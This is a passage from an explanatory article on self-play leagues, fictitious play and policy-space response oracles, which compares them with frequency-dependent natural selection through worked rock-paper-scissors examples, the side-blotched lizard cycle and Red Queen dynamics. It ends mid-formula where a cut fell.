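# Self-play leagues and co-training as competition among model variants

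## Fixed objectives, moving objectives and natural selection

Self-play leagues and co-training are ways of training AI systems in which several versions of a model serve as one another's opponents or partners. Researchers have applied them mainly to games such as Go, poker and StarCraft II, and more recently to language models. Unlike in ordinary training, the score that guides training depends on which other versions are present.

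Ordinary training starts from one neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A loss function turns the network's errors on some body of data into a single number, and gradient descent lowers that number by many small changes to the weights. With weights θ, loss L and step size η, each step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The function L stays the same throughout. A given set of weights would earn the same loss in the first hour of the run as in the last, and no rival set of weights has any bearing on it. This is single-trajectory training: one model, one path through the space of possible weights.

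Suppose we train a model on the results of a game instead of a loss. Let π be its policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and let σ be the opponents it meets. Training tries to raise the average payoff u(π, σ), which can fall even if π stays the same, because σ can change. Always throwing rock wins every round against scissors players and loses every round once they switch to paper. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between static and changing objectives, and observe that most attempts to evolve solutions with language models still use a static one.

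### Opponents and equilibria

A variant is one of several sets of weights that engineers train or play against each other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe most self-play methods as a single loop. Engineers keep a pool of policies and, for each policy, an opponent mixture, which is a list of probabilities that sets how often it plays each of the others. They train a new policy against opponents drawn from the pool, add it to the pool, measure how the members perform against each other, and recompute the opponent mixtures for the next round. A pool that holds both frozen and still-learning variants is a league, as in AlphaStar's league for StarCraft II.

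The objective u(π, σ) changes only when the mixture σ changes. If σ stops changing, the objective is as fixed as an ordinary loss function, no matter how many variants the pool contains.

Rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, is enough to illustrate the game theory.

| Term | Meaning | In rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A model's opponents are itself or its own earlier versions | A learner practises against yesterday's copy, which threw mostly scissors |
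| Opponent mixture | The probabilities with which a learner meets each possible opponent | Half the opponents throw rock, a quarter paper, a quarter scissors |
| Zero-sum game | The players' payoffs always add up to zero | Paper gets +1 against rock, and rock gets −1 |
| Best response | The strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture | Against the half-rock mixture, always paper |
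| Non-transitive cycle | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper |
| Nash equilibrium | A set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own | Both players throw each move a third of the time |
| Exploitability | How much a worst-case opponent can win against a strategy | 1 for always rock, 0.25 for the half-rock mixture, 0 for equal thirds |

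The 0.25 is paper's average payoff. Paper beats the half of the opponents that throw rock, draws with the quarter that throw paper and loses to the quarter that throw scissors, so it averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25. Against the same opponents, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25. The best response to σ is the strategy π that maximises u(π, σ). In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of σ is the payoff that the best response earns against it.

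Cycles make the choice of opponents difficult. In a transitive game, as Zhang and colleagues define it, A must beat C whenever A beats B and B beats C, so one ranking describes the whole pool and a variant that beats the champion also beats everyone the champion beat. In a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors, a variant can beat the newest opponent and still lose to one from three rounds ago.

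A Nash equilibrium strategy also may not be the best response to a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time averages exactly 0 against every opponent, including one that always throws rock and would lose every round to paper. Researchers usually can't compute the equilibrium in large games, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Exploitability is hard to measure exactly for much the same reason. Researchers can train an adversary and see how much it wins, but a better adversary might win more, so the result is only a lower bound.

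### What natural selection requires

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual short statement of the conditions for natural selection. His 1978 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, has three conditions: variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals) and differential reproduction (different variants leave different numbers of offspring).

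Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, tests statements of these conditions on awkward cases, some of which carry over fairly directly to machine learning. If disease kills type B faster than type A and nobody reproduces, the share of A rises, but Godfrey-Smith treats this culling as a part of natural selection that is not sufficient alone. The same applies to a league that discards weak variants but never copies strong ones. In another case, every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Each individual leaves the same number of offspring, but A takes over because it reproduces faster, multiplying by 2 per day while B multiplies by about 1.41.

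Godfrey-Smith also leaves out requirements that would exclude AI training from the start. Variation need not be random, so changes that gradient descent directs towards a higher score can qualify. A breeder can do the selecting. Copies need not be exact, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than random members of their parents' generation.

Single-trajectory training still doesn't qualify as natural selection, because it has no population. The weights after each step closely resemble the weights before it, which is a kind of heredity, but there are never two variants at the same time that could leave different numbers of descendants. Population-based training, the method used to train the Capture the Flag population and evolve its rewards, creates such variants by overwriting weak models with altered copies of strong ones.

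### Success that depends on who is common

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, define frequency-dependent selection as selection in which fitness depends on the relative prevalence of the alternative strategies. If Sⱼ is the share of type j in the population and Wᵢⱼ is the effect of type j on the fitness of type i, then the fitness of type i is

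Wᵢ = Σⱼ WᵢⱼSⱼ,

and its share in the next generation is Sᵢ × Wᵢ / W̄, where W̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The sum has the same form as the payoff against an opponent mixture, with population shares in place of matchmaking probabilities.

Suppose the same half-rock population scores 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, since fitness cannot be negative. Paper's fitness is then 1.25, rock's is 1 and scissors' is 0.75. After one generation, paper has risen from 25 to 31.25 per cent, scissors has fallen to 18.75 per cent and rock is still at 50 per cent. Selection changes the shares gradually, whereas a player computing a best response would have switched to paper at once. As paper becomes more common, scissors' fitness rises.

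The textbook case in nature is the side-blotched lizard of California. Sinervo and Lively followed the males on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces their 1996 report. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and defend large territories. Blue-throated males are less aggressive and defend smaller ones. Yellow-throated males defend no territory, look like females and mate by stealth.

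Sinervo and Lively measured a male's success by the females on his home range. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females to which a blue male had exclusive access by 0.11 and increased the number for a yellow male by 0.23. Each orange neighbour also raised a yellow male's share of females who overlapped with several males by 0.54. Blue males gained 0.25 shared females for each yellow neighbour. So orange beats blue, yellow beats orange and blue beats yellow. The population cycled accordingly, with blue peaking in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

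That is barely one full cycle. Friedman and colleagues had 25 years of counts and the results of an experiment. In 1999 researchers seeded three other outcrops with laboratory-bred lizards, making a different colour variant most common on each. The data confirmed that the variants' relative frequencies drive the cycle, which takes four to five years, though climate also synchronised the separate populations within ten generations. The estimates differ from rock-paper-scissors in that each type of lizard does worst against its own kind, whereas rock draws with rock. This penalty for being common gives the lizards a stable mixed equilibrium.

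Sinervo and Lively put the heritability of throat colour at 0.96 in 1996, but its inheritance has since proved more complicated. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) traced orange and blue to two versions of a stretch of DNA that regulates a single gene. Yellow males appear to develop from the same genetic background as blue ones. In simulations, this arrangement maintained the three types better than three separate gene versions did, so a strategy can evidently persist in a cycle without its own genetic variant.

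### Escalation and fluctuation

The Red Queen comes from palaeontology. Leigh Van Valen argued in 1973 that within most groups of organisms, a lineage's risk of extinction stays roughly constant no matter how long it has lasted. In *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, Solé (2022) writes the law as N(t) = N₀e^(−δt), where N₀ is the original number of species and δ is the extinction rate. Solé asks why modern mammals should be as likely to die out as their ancestors of 200 million years ago if evolution improves species.

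Van Valen answered that a species' rivals improve too. He wrote that each species plays something close to a zero-sum game against the others, and that "no species can ever win" (reprinted in OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen*). The name "Red Queen" comes from the Lewis Carroll character who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place.

Palaeontologists have disputed the extinction law ever since. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) recounts that the idea survived because evolutionary geneticists adopted it for their own purposes. For AI training, the relevant meaning of Red Queen dynamics is continual adaptation to rivals that are also adapting, which may leave relative standing unchanged. Van Valen did not deny that species improve over time, so ability can rise while relative standing stays constant.

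Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, separate escalation from fluctuation. In escalation both sides push along one scale, as when camellias grow thicker fruit walls and the weevils that feed on them grow longer snouts. Later types beat all earlier ones. In fluctuation, parasites adapt to whichever host type is common, rare hosts escape and multiply until the parasites catch up with them, and old types return. (Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a "chase", in which victims keep evolving new traits and exploiters follow.)

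Biologists distinguish escalation from fluctuation by testing organisms against opponents from other points in time. In an escalating arms race between bacteria and phages (the viruses that infect them), evolved bacteria still resist ancestral phages and evolved phages can still infect ancestral bacteria, according to *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports a different pattern on horse chestnut leaves, where phages infected bacteria from the recent past best and did worse on bacteria from four months earlier. In the laboratory experiment described in *Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen*, protective microbes from the fourth round suppressed a pathogen better than those from the fifth. Machine-learning researchers can easily run the same kind of test by saving old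 variants and playing new ones against them.

One form can turn into the other. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a bacterium and a phage whose long arms race gave way to fluctuation as resistance increasingly reduced the bacterium's fitness. The same pair escalated in rich liquid medium and fluctuated in soil. They also expect ordinary competitors to diverge until they hardly compete, which ends the race. Variants in a zero-sum game have no other niche to move into, so in this respect artificial contests may sustain Red Queen dynamics better than many natural ones.

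### Why the comparison is in dispute

Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans ended up wanting many other things. Writers on AI risk often reason from this that training might likewise produce models with goals nobody intended. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the comparison by arguing that both processes blindly adjust inner parameters to produce an outward behaviour. The main difference it concedes is that natural selection had to store its results in about 750 megabytes of DNA. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the analogy it attacks in similar terms, with an "outer" algorithm (evolution or gradient descent) that edits an "inner" one (the brain or the trained network).

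Other critics emphasize that natural selection works on many variants at once and gradient descent on only one, so nothing in ordinary training corresponds to being rare or having rivals. Defenders reply that both processes take small local steps without foresight, and that some mathematical models of selection reduce to climbing a gradient. This reply is good for selection on a fixed landscape but much weaker for the lizards, whose landscape changes whenever their numbers shift. Leagues and co-trained models restore some of what the critics find missing. How far they amount to frequency-dependent selection depends on details of their design, which five questions help identify.

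1. **Does the objective depend on which variants are present?** Hold one variant's weights still, change the others, and see whether its score changes. Training against a fixed set of opponents fails this test, however strong they are.

2. **Do several variants coexist in proportions that matter?** A lone learner that plays only its latest copy has a moving objective and no population. In a league the proportions exist, but a matchmaking rule written by engineers may set them, where among lizards reproduction does. The yellow males are a reminder that strategies can also coexist without separate lineages, as when one network plays a mixture.

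3. **Does the procedure copy winners and remove losers?** A variant that wins every match and sits frozen in an archive has influence over what others learn, but it has no offspring.

4. **Does absolute ability rise, or only relative standing?** A learner that wins half its games against its current self may be improving quickly, going in circles or standing still. Matches against old variants, outside opponents and purpose-trained adversaries can tell these apart.

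5. **Does the reward itself vary and pass to copies, or only the policy?** The reward is the signal that training uses to adjust a policy. Designers usually write one reward, such as +1 for a win, for all variants, and selection can then change only how a variant plays. If each variant carries its own reward and its copies inherit it, selection can also change what the variants learn to pursue.

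## Plain self-play and fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors

In the simplest form of self-play, a learner's only opponent is its own latest version. It trains until it beats that version, the new version becomes the opponent, and the process repeats. Whether the learner improves overall depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of two simpler games. Self-play works in the first, where a rating decides every match, but it can cycle without improving in the second, where each agent's wins and losses cancel out.

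### Ratings and remainders

Let φ(v, w) be the payoff to an agent with weights v against an agent with weights w, for instance v's probability of winning minus one half. Since the game is zero-sum, φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). Balduzzi and colleagues give each agent a rating f(v), which is its average payoff against all agents, and write

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + ψ(v, w).

The bracketed term is the transitive part, and ψ is whatever the ratings don't explain. The ratings already account for every agent's average, so ψ averages to zero for each agent. This means no agent is better overall in ψ, and any gain against some opponents is offset by an equal loss against others.

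Suppose agent A beats agent B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If each agent scores 0 against itself, A averages (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, B averages 0 and C averages −1.

| Match | Payoff | Difference of ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B against C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C against A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The last column is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 3.

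The ratings depend on which agents go into the average. With three copies of C in the population instead of one, A's rating falls to 0.2 and B's rises to 1.6, so B overtakes A although no agent plays differently. Fitness under frequency-dependent selection shifts with the population in the same way. In a purely transitive game, the extra copies would shift all ratings by the same amount and would not change the ranking.

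Self-play suits transitive games, where φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), because v can do better against w only by raising f(v), which helps equally against every opponent. A single fixed opponent would therefore be enough in theory, but in practice win rates flatten out. The Elo system models the probability that v beats w as 1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))), where α is a positive constant. Gradient training follows the slope of this curve, which is α/4 between equals and only about 0.01α once v wins 99 per cent of its games. A learner this far ahead of its opponent gets almost no signal, so self-play replaces the opponent with an equal one each time.

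In the cyclic part of a game, beating the latest version no longer guarantees beating the earlier ones.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the failure with a game that has no transitive part at all. Each agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) in a disc, and the payoff is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. So v beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn clockwise. Three points spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle form a rock-paper-scissors game. The point at the centre draws with every opponent and is the game's Nash equilibrium.

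Self-play moves v along the gradient of φ with respect to v, with the opponent w held fixed. This gradient is (w₂, −w₁). The opponent is a copy of the learner, so w = v and the gradient becomes (v₂, −v₁). It is perpendicular to v and points clockwise, so it never points towards the centre, where the equilibrium is.

With step size η, the next version is (v₁ + ηv₂, v₂ − ηv₁). Its payoff against the previous version is η(v₁² + v₂²), which is always positive, so each new version beats the last. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the learner moves to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, −0.2), turning about 5.7 degrees with each update.

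Each step also lengthens v by about half a per cent, which would eventually take it out of the disc. Rescaling v to length 1 after every update prevents this without changing the angles, and the winner depends only on the angles. With rescaling, the payoffs against the starting version are as follows.

| Version | Total turn (degrees) | Payoff against version 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 91.4 | 1.00 |
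| 31 | 177.0 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 182.7 | −0.05 |
| 47 | 268.4 | −1.00 |
| 63 | 359.8 | −0.004 |
| 64 | 365.5 | 0.10 |

Versions 32 to 63 all lose to version 0. A smaller step only delays the first defeat, which comes at version 315 with η = 0.01.

In the first half-turn, from version 0 to version 31, each version beats every earlier one, so a researcher who stopped the run there would mistake the cycle for steady improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that researchers have only partly observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would see no reason to keep rock, even though it beats scissors.

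When the old versions are kept as opponents, the learner faces one picked at random. Because the payoff is linear in w, its average payoff is the same as against a single opponent at the average position of the old versions. After a full turn, the average position of versions 0 to 62 is almost exactly the centre of the disc, where there is nothing to exploit.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, a method from game theory, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of everything the other player has chosen so far. George W. Brown proposed it in an unpublished report for the RAND Corporation in 1949 and in print in 1951. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game the worst-case payoffs of these averages approach the value of the game, so their exploitability goes to zero.

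In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Their records are then identical, so one table covers both. The last column gives the totals that rock, paper and scissors would each have earned against the record so far. Each player next chooses the move with the highest total.

| Round | Choice | Record (R, P, S) | Average (%) | Totals for R, P, S |
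|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 50, 50, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 33, 67, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 25, 75, 0 | −3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | 20, 60, 20 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | 17, 50, 33 | −1, −1, 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 14, 43, 43 | 0, −2, 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 13, 38, 50 | 1, −3, 2 |
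| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 11, 33, 56 | 2, −4, 2 |
| 10 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 20, 30, 50 | 2, −3, 1 |

The choices keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors, in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but their average settles. Rock, paper and scissors make up 40, 27 and 33 per cent of the choices after 100 rounds, and 34.0, 32.7 and 33.3 per cent after 10,000. The exploitability of the average falls from 0.5 after round 4 to 0.07 after round 100 and 0.0067 after round 10,000.

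So the record approaches equilibrium, but the current choice is as exploitable in round 10,000 as in round 1. To play the equilibrium strategy, a player has to draw a move at random from the record.

Robinson's proof tracks the gap between the two players' best totals against the record of past play. If every option is a best response at some point during a stretch of t rounds, the gap at the end of the stretch is at most 4at, where a is the largest payoff in the game. If some option is never a best response during the stretch, play proceeds exactly as it would in a smaller game without that option, for which the proof can assume the theorem already holds. In both cases the gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap per round shrinks to zero.

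Convergence can be slow. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, by Cloud, Wang and Kerr, spells out the worst-case bound implicit in Robinson's argument, under which exploitability in a three-by-three game could fall as slowly as t^(−1/4). In the table it falls roughly as t^(−1/2), and Cloud and colleagues proved that breaking ties at random gives no better rate in rock-paper-scissors. They attribute the slowness to the lengthening runs, in which the learner overshoots the equilibrium by more and more rounds. In their modified version, each player works out the opponent's next best response, adds it to the opponent's record, and responds to that. This takes two best responses per round instead of one, but exploitability falls in proportion to 1/t.

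Answering only the last move also works in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but only because the game is perfectly balanced. The choices cycle through rock, paper and scissors, so they average a third each within three rounds. If rock's win over scissors counted double, the equilibrium would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, but a player who answered only the last move would follow the same cycle and still average a third each. An opponent could then earn 1/3 per round against that average by playing rock every time. By Robinson's theorem, fictitious play would become unexploitable in this game too.

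The guarantee does not extend to every game. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, describes a non-zero-sum three-by-three game, found by Lloyd Shapley, in which the averages never converge. Berger also notes that Brown's players updated in turn, whereas players in nearly all later work update at the same time. Robinson's proof covers both versions.

### Replacing exact answers with learning

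Each iteration of fictitious play finds a best response and updates an average strategy. Both steps are trivial in rock-paper-scissors because there are only three moves. In poker, finding an exact best response requires working through every state of the game at each iteration. Averaging is also harder. A strategy that folds early almost never reaches the last betting round, so it should barely affect the average strategy for that round, but simply averaging the action probabilities at each decision would give it too much weight.

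Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, replaced both operations with learning. If the opponent's average strategy stays fixed, it is part of the environment, so reinforcement learning (improving a policy by trial and error on the rewards it earns) can find an approximate best response. To learn the average strategy, the player stores examples of its own past behaviour and learns to imitate them. The examples have the right weights if the player draws one old best response at the start of a game and follows it to the end, because a strategy that folds early then contributes few examples from late in the game.

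Approximate best responses are good enough because Leslie and Collins had already proved that fictitious play still converges as long as the errors eventually vanish. Averaging also makes each best response easier to learn. By round 1,000, one more entry changes the opponent's average by only a thousandth, so last round's solution is nearly right and needs only a little more training.

Heinrich and colleagues compared the learned version with exact fictitious play on small poker games, running each for 300 seconds. The exact method did clearly better in six-card Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker with two betting rounds, but it improved more slowly than the learned version when the deck had 60 cards. They also tested a game equivalent to the last betting round of Texas Hold'em, using an expert's estimates of which hands each player was likely to hold. There the learned version reduced exploitability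 to 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds because it spent time on every state, however unlikely.

These players used simple counting tables for their averages. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each player two neural networks and two memories. One memory holds recent play, from which the first network learns a best response to the opponents. The other holds the player's own best-response actions, which the second network learns to imitate. In each game the player follows its best response with probability 0.1 and its average strategy otherwise. It has to follow the best response some of the time to produce new examples for the average.

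In Leduc Hold'em, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06. Heinrich and Silver then changed its parts one at a time. The memory of the player's own behaviour normally uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample in which every past action is equally likely to appear. When they replaced this with a window of recent actions, training diverged. When they raised the probability of playing the best response from 0.1 to 0.5, progress stalled.

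Heinrich and Silver also tested DQN, a reinforcement-learning method that had done well on single-player Atari games. Its current strategy remained highly exploitable, as expected of a poker player that never randomises. More surprisingly, the average of its strategies over time did not approach equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to DQN's experience, which covers a narrow and shifting set of situations because its opponents always play their latest strategy. Averaging the strategies afterwards was not enough, because DQN needed to face the average strategy as an opponent during training.

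Their largest test was two-player Limit Texas Hold'em, where the neural player lost to the three best programs of the 2014 computer poker competition by 14, 17 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. These results put the neural player near the top half of the competition, without the hand-built simplifications of the game that its rivals relied on.

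Stored opponents also helped in experiments by Balduzzi and colleagues on two highly cyclic resource-allocation games. In Colonel Blotto, each player spreads ten coins over three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. In Differentiable Lotto, a related but smoother game, players position servers to attract customers. Plain self-play, represented by its final agent, did worst of four methods in both games. Training against a uniform mixture of all earlier agents, which is close to fictitious play, did about as well as training against a Nash mixture of them (the idea behind policy-space response oracles). When Balduzzi and colleagues let self-play keep every agent it had produced, it still came last in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, and it did slightly better than both mixture methods in Blotto. Discarding earlier agents apparently caused much of self-play's weakness there.

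### The spinning top

Storing every version soon takes a lot of storage, so it matters how many old opponents a learner needs. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the number depends on the learner's skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top standing on its point, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. A few strategies at the bottom lose to nearly everything, a great many in the middle beat one another in loops, and a few very strong ones are at the top, where style hardly matters. They argue that games people enjoy tend to have this shape because players want both a sense of progress and a variety of styles that counter each other.

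Long cycles provably exist in games where players can send enough information through their moves. Suppose each player can send n bits this way while both sides can still win. Then one can write about 2ⁿ strategies that each begin by spelling out an identity number. Both players look up the pair of numbers in a shared table and play out the result it gives, losing on purpose if necessary. Since the table can hold any pattern of results, it can hold a cycle through all the strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of results among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

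No sensible player would use these strategies, and the theorem doesn't locate the cycles that matter in training. To study those cycles, Czarnecki and colleagues use a simplified game made of layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and all cycles stay within a layer. The learner keeps a fixed-size set of opponents, and a new strategy must beat all of them before it replaces one. If the set contains a complete layer, a new strategy from that layer would have to beat a copy of itself, so any strategy that succeeds must come from a higher layer. Progress is therefore guaranteed when the set is at least as large as the largest layer the learner still has to cross. A learner that starts above the largest layer in the game, for instance because it first imitated human experts, needs a smaller set.

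This guarantee is only theoretical, because measuring the widest layer requires searching the whole game, and anyone who could do that would not need self-play. Czarnecki and colleagues instead tested the prediction on samples. For each of nine games, they generated about 1,000 agents, mostly from standard search programs set to different depths, including some designed to lose. They then grouped the agents into clusters by computing a Nash equilibrium, setting aside the strategies it used, and repeating the process with the rest. The clusters were largest at intermediate strength.

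They also ran a simple learner on these samples. It started with a store of the weakest agents as opponents and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest agent that could beat the store on average, a deliberately pessimistic choice. With a small store, the learner got caught in loops. Above a critical store size, it reached the strongest agents in almost every game. A purely transitive game needed only one stored opponent, while no store size was enough in the disc game, which has no strongest agent to reach. The test tracked the current opponents, not the long-run average that fictitious play would use.

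A thousand agents are a tiny sample of the possible strategies, since even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct ones. The Go results also come from a three-by-three board, and search programs might cycle differently from people.

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in more than a billion records of human games from two online chess servers. They divided players into narrow bands of Elo rating, treated each band as a strategy and averaged the results between bands. In every year from 2013 to 2020, the size of the equilibrium clusters and the number of three-way loops passing through a band both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700. When they ran the fixed-store learner on these data, it converged once it had about 50 stored strategies, and the largest clusters were not much bigger than that.

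The results fit the hypothesis well, but the method may have contributed to the fit. Each rating band mixes thousands of people with different styles, so a loop among three bands is not a loop among three ways of playing. Any average above zero counts as a win, so chance alone can create loops between neighbouring bands. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the result that Elo ratings predict, which is transitive by construction. Such gaps are probably most common at the extremes, where there are few players, and filling them this way would remove loops there but leave them in the crowded middle. They find that most players are in the 1300–1700 range, and suggest that players get stuck there because of the many counter-strategies. The study makes the spinning top more plausible for chess, but it is weak evidence for the figure of 50.

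### Opponents that have stopped learning

Unlike a lizard colour that has died out, which no longer affects the mating success of the others, a stored opponent can affect training long after anyone would choose to play it. In the table above, the learner abandons rock after round 1, but that single entry still affects its choice in round 10. The entry makes scissors' total after round 9 2 instead of 3, which ties scissors with rock, so the learner switches instead of throwing scissors again.

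Fictitious play therefore has an objective that depends on frequencies, but these are frequencies in a history. They also change by a different rule from natural selection, which cannot increase a type that has no members. In fictitious play, only the best response gains an entry, however small its advantage, and it may have no earlier entries, as with paper in round 2. Entries in the record do not reproduce, and a store of fixed size drops its oldest member regardless of how good an opponent it was. The neural version does not keep separate opponents, since one network imitates the whole mixture.

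Training against stored opponents builds the biologists' test against past rivals into the objective, which immediately penalises a version that beats the newest rival by becoming vulnerable to an old one. Where a game has a transitive part, this pushes the learner from fluctuation towards escalation. In a purely cyclic game, escalation is impossible, and a long memory can only damp the swings of the average strategy. Regularisation, which penalises a learner for straying from a reference policy, can have a similar effect without stored opponents.

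Sampling uniformly from the record of past opponents is also inefficient, because the learner plays as many games against an opponent it always beats as against one it keeps losing to. AlphaStar's league avoids much of this waste by sampling difficult opponents more often.

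## Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a training method that chooses a learner's opponents by solving a small game in which each move is a whole policy. PSRO measures how the stored policies perform against each other and uses the results to calculate which ones to train against, whereas fictitious play gives all past opponents equal weight.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method after finding that agents trained together adapt too closely to each other. They trained several pairs of agents, differing only in their random seeds, to play laser tag, a grid-world game in which an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. They then swapped partners between pairs. On one small map, two agents scored a combined 30.44 points if they had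 trained together and 20.03 if they hadn't, a loss of 34 per cent. On a larger map, where agents could see less of the action, the loss was 72 per cent. A parallel version of PSRO cut these losses to 5.5 and 15 per cent.

### The algorithm

In a symmetric two-player game, PSRO works as follows.

1. Start with a pool that contains one policy, usually one that acts at random.
2. Play the policies in the pool against each other and record the average results in a table. This is the empirical payoff table, so called because its entries are estimates from simulated games.
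3. Solve the table for an opponent mixture. Any rule that turns the table into probabilities will do, and Lanctot and colleagues call such a rule a meta-strategy solver.
4. Train a new policy against the mixture, drawing one frozen opponent from it at the start of each game. Because the opponents are frozen, any reinforcement-learning algorithm can find an approximate best response, as in the learned version of fictitious play. The "oracle" in the method's name is whatever procedure supplies this response.
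5. Add the new policy to the pool, play it against the others to fill in the missing entries, and go back to step 3.

The rule in step 3 determines which learning method PSRO becomes. Several older methods are PSRO with a particular mixture, as can be seen in rock-paper-scissors when the pool starts with only rock.

| Opponent mixture | Resulting method | Policies added after rock |
|---|---|---|
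| Only the newest policy in the pool | Iterated best response | Paper, scissors, rock, paper and so on for ever |
| Every policy in the pool equally | Fictitious play | Paper three times, scissors five times, then rock again |
| A Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle | Paper, scissors, then stop |

With the Nash mixture, the first table has one entry, rock against rock, so the mixture is all rock and the best response is paper. In the table for rock and paper, paper wins, so the mixture moves entirely to paper and the best response is scissors. In the table for all three moves, the equilibrium mixture is a third of each. No response earns more than 0 against that mixture, so the method stops. Iterated best response also finds all three moves, but it never mixes them. Fictitious play adds paper two more times before it tries scissors, because it can change the mixture only by adding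 more copies of a policy.

The stopping rule works in any finite symmetric zero-sum game. No policy in the pool can earn more than 0 against the equilibrium of the pool's table, so a response that does must be new. Because the game has a finite number of strategies, there are eventually no new ones to add. Once no response earns more than 0, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game, not only of the table. Rock-paper-scissors is also a worst case, since the pool has to include every strategy before the method can stop.

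In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace double oracle to 2003 work by McMahan and colleagues on planning against an adversary. That year Ficici and Pollack, who studied artificial co-evolution, developed a similar method called Nash memory. Researchers in that field had seen evolving populations cycle and lose traits that later became useful again, so they built archives to preserve those traits. Double oracle needs exact best responses, whereas PSRO accepts approximate ones and estimated payoffs. This lets PSRO handle large games but weakens the stopping rule, since failing to find a profitable response doesn't prove that none exists.

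### Which mixture to train against

Lanctot and colleagues had reservations about both the equal mixture and the Nash mixture. Fictitious play, which uses the equal mixture, ignores the table. Double oracle, which uses the Nash mixture, leaves out policies that have no weight in the equilibrium, so a new policy may never train against them. If the pool contains rock and paper, for example, scissors trains only against paper. This does no harm in a game with three moves, but in a more complex game the new policy might never learn to handle the opponent that was left out.

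As a compromise, they gave every policy a minimum share. Their preferred solver, projected replicator dynamics, starts from the standard mathematical model of frequency-dependent selection. If x and y are the two players' mixtures and A is the payoff table, the weight of the first player's policy k changes at the rate

dxₖ/dt = xₖ[(Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy].

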